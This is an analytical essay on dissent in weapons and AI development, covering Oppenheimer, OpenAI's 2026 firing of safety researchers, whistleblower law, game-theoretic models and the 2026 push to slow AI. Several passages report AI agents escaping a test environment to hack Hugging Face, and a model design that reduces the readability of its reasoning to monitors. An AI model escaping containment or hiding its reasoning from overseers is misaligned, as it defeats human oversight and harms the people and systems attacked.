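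A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and reported his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer had no security clearance, so he could not see documents that the AEC's lawyer used in cross-examination. Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. Vannevar Bush told the board that nobody should lose the right to serve the country for expressing strong opinions. Isidor Rabi objected that if the AEC did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him.

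Rabi was right about the AEC, but other parts of the government also consulted Oppenheimer. He needed his clearance for that work, so revoking it stopped him from advising any of them.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about him. On 29 June, a day before his contract would have expired, the AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. They cited his associations and "defects" of character instead of the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the bomb in 1949, dissented. Officially, Oppenheimer did not lose his clearance for his advice, and he had in fact lied to security officers eleven years earlier. But it is doubtful that anyone would have reopened the matter without the quarrel over the bomb.

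Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, and many physicists shunned Teller for years. It is hard to tell how many advisers became more cautious, because there is no record of the advice they withheld. The hearing did not silence everyone. Rabi, who had defended Oppenheimer, helped to persuade Eisenhower to create the President's Science Advisory Committee three years later, and Hans Bethe publicly opposed missile defence in 1968. But both were eminent and had secure university posts, and a young scientist at a weapons laboratory had much more to fear.

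In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She said that the AEC had broken its own rules and that later evidence had confirmed that the process was unfair.

### Silence as a condition of leaving

Companies can penalise critics financially, though they usually cannot revoke a security clearance. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Such a promise forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential, and it binds people when they would otherwise be freest to speak.

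After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it had voided them for all current and former employees in May 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In July whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements might penalise staff who went to federal regulators. The company replied that its policy protected their right to approach any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked to see the documents.

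In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and only seven gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and support open criticism that protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

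### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July the company's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI so that safety work can keep up.

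All three had also pressed companies to preserve *monitorability*, people's ability to follow what a model is thinking. Current models write out working notes, known as a chain of thought, and investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from them. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so it can do more without leaving notes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, shared the general worry but said Astra had not gone far in that direction.

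*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had written a similar proposal and was helping METR, and Balesni later sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

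On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

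The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say its article damaged their work on industry-wide limits. They say that Korbak followed the rules in place while OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni kept his managers informed. They also say that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

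Korbak's statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, adds that OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, and he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes a post in which Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI had punished them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

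OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to monitorability. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself.

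The two sides agree on several facts, including the leak inquiry, the contact with outsiders and Wang's access to the email. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rule each of them broke. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports only that the company found a "pattern of misconduct". Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies being the source. The timing fits both accounts, since the dismissals followed both a leak and months of advocacy.

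OpenAI does not seem to have dismissed people for open criticism alone. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that summer's letter calling for pacing, and the company dismissed three people. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* records that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This does not settle the narrower charge that OpenAI punished employees for contact with outsiders who could act on the criticism. The most useful evidence would be how it treated other employees who had used Signal for work, or kept access they no longer needed, but had not campaigned for anything. As with Oppenheimer, the researchers may have broken a rule that their employer would have overlooked in someone else.

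The dismissals can frighten other staff whatever the motive. *Understanding AI* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial cannot reassure anyone. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so under their own names. They had also seen an earlier case in January, when, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

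Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But later in October, OpenAI announced a pilot that placed METR staff inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

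### The employer's case

OpenAI had good reasons to protect its designs. A new architecture can be worth billions of dollars, and a company cannot keep one secret if each employee decides privately what is safe to share. Anthropic faced the same problem when it gave METR "employee-like access" that autumn. Anthropic told its staff to share information freely, except about model architectures, because the risk of leaks was high.

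A leak can also speed up the race. If competitors learn that a less readable design works better, they have a reason to copy it. Pachocki worried about this after the article on Astra appeared, and the dismissed researchers also wanted to prevent it.

Managers also need to trust their staff for more ordinary reasons. If they expect colleagues to pass on what they say, they will discuss sensitive matters with fewer people, and safety staff may be the first they leave out. They will also hesitate to let in outside evaluators if their own employees ignore limits on sharing information. Disappearing messages weaken trust further because the employer cannot check afterwards what someone disclosed. Korbak replied that such messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

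These are good arguments for clear rules, but weaker ones for dismissing people without a written explanation. OpenAI could have given the researchers specific reasons in confidence and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence, without publishing any designs. But a review can still be unfair if the people running it are. Oppenheimer had a formal hearing, written charges and a lawyer, and still lost his security clearance.

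### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower law for private companies covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's general rule protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. In September 2025 the state passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that also protects some reports about dangers that are not illegal. The table compares SB 53 with the European Union's rules and a bill before the US Congress.

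| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law |
| Who has protection | Employees, but only those who handle serious safety risks if no law has been broken | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
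| Subject of the report | A breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security against theft |
| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

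If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects an employee who reports it only if they have reasonable cause to believe it poses a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or one that escapes control. The Hugging Face hack was the right kind of event, but an employee who had foreseen it would also have needed reasonable cause to expect damage on that scale. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

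The law also leaves out many of the people best placed to notice a problem. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models, but amendments removed contractors from the law's protection, according to the California State Assembly. The law does not protect outside evaluators either, or employees for talking to them. It would therefore not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, though it might cover his warnings to his managers.

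Companies that retaliate face a maximum state fine of $10,000. That is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under the law. An employee with $2 million in shares who sees a 5 per cent chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $100,000, ten times the fine. Private lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. Once the employee has shown that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule suits cases like Oppenheimer's, where the employer can point to a genuine offence.

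Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint, but the directors may still read it and do nothing. Companies' own policies can cover more subjects than the law does, but the company decides what they mean. In October, OpenAI and its former researchers disagreed about what its policies meant.

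The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several of these gaps. It sets no threshold of deaths or damage, covers contractors, and offers reinstatement and double back pay. It would prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Like SB 53, it would not protect someone who took a warning to a journalist.

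An employee whose only complaint is that the company is moving too fast may have nothing to report under the American rules. Neither California nor Congress limits how fast companies can develop AI. Both SB 53 and the federal bill also require a specific danger, while the danger from a race tends to build up over many decisions that may each look acceptable. Such an employee would do better to report a particular result of the hurry. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a test promised in the framework breaks the law, and any employee may report it. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so staff there can similarly report a failure to do so.

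California's courts may soon widen the definition of unlawful conduct. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair business practices. If the courts agree, careless testing could be illegal even where no AI law forbids it, and California's general whistleblower rule would protect employees who reported it. But the suit is about missing safeguards, so a company with adequate ones could still race as fast as it liked.

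## How the rival reads and answers dissent

Dissenters usually address their own government or employer, but rivals listen too. Visible dissent may reassure a rival, because a country whose experts resist a weapon looks less likely to use it. It may also encourage the rival to press ahead while its opponent is divided. The spiral model predicts the first response, and the deterrence model predicts the second. Neither model covers a rival that thinks the dissent is staged and ignores it.

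### When a public message changes a conflict

The economists Baliga and Sjöström worked out in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) when someone with well-known views can change a conflict just by speaking in public. In their model, leaders A and B each choose a hawkish action, such as building a weapon, or a dovish one. Acting hawkishly has a cost, and neither leader knows the other's cost. Before they choose, an "extremist" who knows A's cost sends a public message. A hawkish extremist wants A to be hawkish and a dovish one wants A to be dovish, but both want B to be dovish.

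A leader who is hawkish against a dovish opponent gains μ, and one who is dovish against a hawkish opponent loses d. If d is larger than μ, the two sides' actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that each leader has more reason to be hawkish when the other is likely to be hawkish too. Here are A's payoffs when d = 6, μ = 2 and c = 4.

| Complements | B is hawkish | B is dovish |
|---|---|---|
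| A is hawkish | −4 | −2 |
| A is dovish | −6 | 0 |

A does best by matching B, as in the Stag Hunt. If μ is larger than d, the actions are *strategic substitutes*, and each leader has less reason to be hawkish when the other is likely to be hawkish. Swapping the two numbers, so that d = 2 and μ = 6, gives this table.

| Substitutes | B is hawkish | B is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish | −4 | 2 |
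| A is dovish | −2 | 0 |

Now A does best by doing the opposite of B. If p is the probability that B is hawkish, A's net gain from being hawkish is

μ − c + (d − μ)p

This is 4p − 2 in the first table and 2 − 4p in the second. So A is hawkish if p is above one half with complements, or below one half with substitutes.

A hawkish extremist can do great harm when actions are complements. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the attack on India's parliament in December 2001 by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored. Pakistan's president had been moving troops away from India, towards the Afghan border, but moved them back after India mobilised. Even if everyone knows that the extremist wants a conflict, each leader expects the other to harden, and so hardens too. The extremist's silence also makes matters slightly worse. The extremist provokes only when A is wavering, so if no provocation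 comes, B concludes that A is probably not wavering and worries more that A is a hawk.

A dovish extremist has no effect in the same situation. The dove wants both leaders to be dovish and would send a calming message whatever A was like, so B learns nothing from it.

With substitutes, the hawk has no effect, while the dove can persuade A to back down, but only by making B tougher. Baliga and Sjöström call the dove's message a "peace rally" and compare it to Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. B takes the rally as a sign that A will back down, so B becomes hawkish, and A then prefers to back down. The table gives the results if each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, with the values of d and μ above.

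| Probability that | No extremist | Hawkish extremist, complements | Dovish extremist, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish | 50% | 63% | 38% |
| B is hawkish | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Both are hawkish | 25% | 36% | 20% |
| Both are dovish | 25% | 17% | 27% |
| Only B is hawkish | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The dove makes a mutual build-up less likely, but makes it more likely that A holds back while B builds. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that nobody can say in general whether such a dove is good for peace.

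These results hold if the leaders are slightly unsure which kind of game they are in, but not if they are very unsure. During the Cold War, many officials were very unsure, and argued for decades about whether toughness made the Soviets back down. Another limit is that the model's extremist can only talk, while real dissenters can get a programme cancelled or offer evidence that a rival can check. A rival has more reason to take either of these seriously than a calming speech.

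### Advice that goes against the adviser's leaning

A listener can learn more from a dissenter who was expected to say the opposite. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational leader uses imperfect advice, and found that biased advisers can be more useful than neutral ones. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this to foreign policy. If an adviser who nearly always favours a policy opposes it, the leader gets a stronger warning than a neutral adviser could give.

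Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that holding back would be safe. A hawkish adviser recommends restraint in 30 per cent of the cases where it is safe and 5 per cent of those where it is not. If the hawk does recommend it, the probability that restraint is safe rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%

A dovish adviser recommends restraint in 95 per cent of safe cases and 70 per cent of dangerous ones. If safe and dangerous cases are equally likely, that recommendation raises the probability that a case is safe from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70).

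Calvert also showed that a leader may be rational to consult people who already agree with him, since their objections are the ones that could change his mind. But *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who eventually replaces even a well-informed adviser whose bias has grown too large.

Rivals can use the same reasoning, but they know the speakers less well. A hawk's call for restraint persuades a rival only if the rival is sure the speaker is a hawk and has no hidden motive.

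### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

While American physicists were refusing money from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Soviet scientists were arguing about how to respond to it. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs that argument from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry.

Soviet leaders at first saw SDI as an attempt to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov chaired an official commission on the technology, which concluded that even prototype laser and beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also organised a public study group with Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, and they worked closely with American scientists. Their group argued for an "asymmetric" response, in which the Soviet Union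 could defeat the American shield cheaply, for instance with decoys or by attacking its satellites, instead of building its own.

Soviet sceptics at first lost the argument over how to respond to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The ministries that built Soviet weapons wanted a programme to match it, and on 15 July 1985 the government approved two large sets of research projects on missile defence and space weapons. Many of the projects were old ones that the ministries had bundled together to protect their funding. Leaders who feared an arms race in space had no alternative to offer. Podvig suggests that the sceptics' studies may even have helped the ministries by recommending further research on beam weapons.

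The scientists' position grew stronger once arms control talks made progress. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans, which went to the Defence Council in July 1987, relied mostly on proven technology and were fairly cheap. One idea was to give a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so the defence would face eight targets soon after launch instead of one.

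The Soviet Union never carried out the plans for its missiles, but having those plans gave its leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts. Officials also lost interest in a space laser called Skif, which had been a priority in 1985. They cancelled its weapon-related experiments in February 1987. A software error kept the test spacecraft from reaching orbit in May, and work had stopped by September.

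Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer turned dissident, made a related argument after Gorbachev let him return to Moscow from internal exile in December 1986. At a forum there in February 1987, he said the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. He compared SDI to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty eliminating them.

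Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits Soviet scientists and their foreign contacts with a large part in Moscow's restraint. The timing is consistent with this, but Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev was also urging him to separate the issues that month. Gorbachev also took only some of Sakharov's advice, keeping the link between SDI and long-range missiles until 1989.

American dissent helped in this case because Soviet scientists could check for themselves the American calculations that decoys would defeat a shield, rather than take them on trust. SDI itself had the opposite effect. Podvig found that it mainly emboldened Soviet officials who benefited from the arms race, and he found no sign that it drove Moscow to negotiate. Those officials still had some influence in 1989 and 1990, when the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end work on an anti-satellite weapon.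 The arms industry saved the weapon, and it entered service in 1991.

### Renouncing biological weapons

Soviet scientists could not calculate whether the United States had stopped making biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped bring about the American decision to stop. In 1963, while advising the US arms control agency, he visited the Army's biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick and asked an officer why the country made such weapons. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that a country with nuclear weapons should not want mass killing to become cheap, because that would help everyone else to catch up.

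In 1969 Meselson put this argument to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who now advised Nixon, and the president announced the decision that November. Other factors also influenced it. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird doubted that the weapons were useful, Britain had proposed a treaty against them, and thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an Army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. Meselson's argument suited a cautious president because it did not depend on Soviet goodwill, since the United States would still have its nuclear weapons if the Soviets cheated.

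The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972. It then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson thought this explanation plausible until the 1990s, when he led an investigation in Sverdlovsk that traced the outbreak to the plant.

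Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the American renunciation was fake. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former arms control negotiator, American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing American programme, which may have encouraged this belief. If he was right, one part of the government was undermining a promise that another part had made sincerely.

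The expansion also had domestic causes. Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s, and in the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted military research partly to win money for molecular biology. It is therefore hard to say how much of the expansion was a response to Nixon. The Soviets might have built as much if the United States had continued its programme, and they could then have cited a real American programme as justification.

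The convention provides for no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have made cheating riskier, though not impossible, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or anthrax. If a visit to a suspect plant had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the work, ten independent visits would expose it with a probability of

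1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Inspections would also have given the Soviets evidence that the Americans had ended their weapons programme. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, found no active programme and changed his mind. But he wrote that his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. Inspections in the 1970s might have given Soviet doubters proof twenty years earlier, but officials who depended on the Soviet programme would still have had reasons to reject that proof.

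### Washington's answer in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on frontier developers to slow down. Staff at several companies had been asking for this since the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Amodei proposed common standards for companies in democratic countries and verifiable agreements with China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

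President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would not happen. He said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not name any. On 14 September he called the slowdown efforts a "SICK conspiracy", according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

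By Calvert's reasoning, the executives' warning should have carried unusual weight, since companies that sell AI rarely ask governments to restrict it. Trump also found this odd but drew the opposite conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed their concerns as "a hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the companies wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If Sacks was right, the executives were arguing for their own interests, and their advice deserved much less weight.

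Sacks also pointed out that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. His challenge was fair, because a company has to give something up to send its message by delaying a model, but not by publishing an essay. But it did not address Amodei's point that one company's restraint would achieve little if the others continued.

Congress was less hostile. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders, but he too worried about America losing its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action to slow the pace, though neither he nor Johnson proposed specific measures.

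### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials objected mostly to what Amodei had said about China. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

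The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the newspaper's editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. Five days later, a longer article, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. As evidence, it cited the companies' continuing investment in computing power, new models and preparations to go public.

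State media had their own reasons to discredit an American critic of China, but the suspicion had some basis. Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead, and his essay included both the slowdown and the chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

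Amodei was addressing both Americans and Beijing. Americans who feared losing to China were more likely to accept a slowdown if chip controls protected the US lead, but those controls gave Beijing a reason to distrust the plan. He might have avoided the problem by writing to each side privately, but then neither could have been sure what he had told the other.

Chinese officials did not deny that AI was dangerous. The day after Amodei's essay was published, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. He also called for faster work on managing AI's security risks. Like many in Washington, he attributed much of the danger to the rival's use of AI.

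### The US-China talks

The two governments were planning to discuss frontier AI safety before Amodei's essay appeared. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that officials would meet in mid-September, before a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping on the 24th. The essay therefore cannot have prompted the talks, though it may have made them more urgent. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

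Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

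Neither government announced a limit on how fast its companies could develop AI, or a way to verify such a limit. The incident channel may be the most useful measure they did announce. If an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain what happened and share evidence. Over time, each side could learn whether the other's explanations were reliable.

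### Dissent inside Chinese developers

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI, hoped that people building the technology in China would reach the same conclusion, and thought it should then be easy to agree on a mutual slowdown. There is little public sign of this so far. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, Chinese developers released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's appeal. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's latest models rejected a slowdown, saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His stated objection was about who would control AI, so it does not show whether he thought the technology was safe.

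On 2 December senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." Gao wanted rules that would make AI systems trustworthy without holding back progress. But he was a government adviser repeating a familiar national priority in public, so his remarks are weak evidence of what engineers at Chinese companies think.

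Chinese AI developers have shown a few signs of concern. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over much human work within 10 to 20 years. His employer had little to gain from that warning, so by Calvert's reasoning it is more informative than Gao's remarks. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Chen did not ask DeepSeek to slow down, and a company's commitments are not dissent by its staff.

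Employees of Chinese developers do not seem to have published letters like those that American staff have signed. They may agree with their employers, or they may object in private because public criticism of a national priority is risky. Foreign reporters cannot easily tell which, and much of the English-language coverage repeats a handful of interviews and conference remarks. The silence is as consistent with fear as with agreement, but Americans who want to keep racing can treat it as proof that China will never slow down.

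Better evidence would be a Chinese developer delaying a model after it failed a safety test. Outsiders could see the delay, and it would hurt the company commercially.

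## The 2026 campaign by AI company staff to slow development

Employees of American AI companies have objected much more openly than their Chinese counterparts. Between July and November 2026 they signed a joint letter, resigned in public and told reporters that their employers' newest models were too dangerous to release. In the same months the companies paused some training, promised to let in outside evaluators and, in Anthropic's case, postponed a major training run. The order of events is consistent with staff influence, but other developments could also explain the companies' decisions. AI agents had been breaking into real companies, the US government had begun to restrict new models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

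### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people learned to understand or control it. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

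The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi thought this careful wording helped attract signatures, because people who considered a slowdown premature could still want a way to slow down later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

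The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later reached 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) provides an online copy of the first day's list, which shows that 267 people signed anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at least four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

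The letter was only partly an act of dissent, because Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Together they employed 76 per cent of the first signatories, who were therefore agreeing with their employers. Meta's staff were in a different position, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Only 5 per cent of the signatures came from Meta, perhaps because signing was riskier there, or because fewer of its employees work on frontier models or share the concern.

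A letter can still be useful when the signers' employers agree with it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That matters if the race is a Stag Hunt, where the main obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the others will cooperate. The letter gave each company better evidence that people at its competitors would welcome a joint slowdown, though it did not commit any company to one.

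### Coxon's resignation

The companies continued developing AI. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra the following week. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved *alignment* (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

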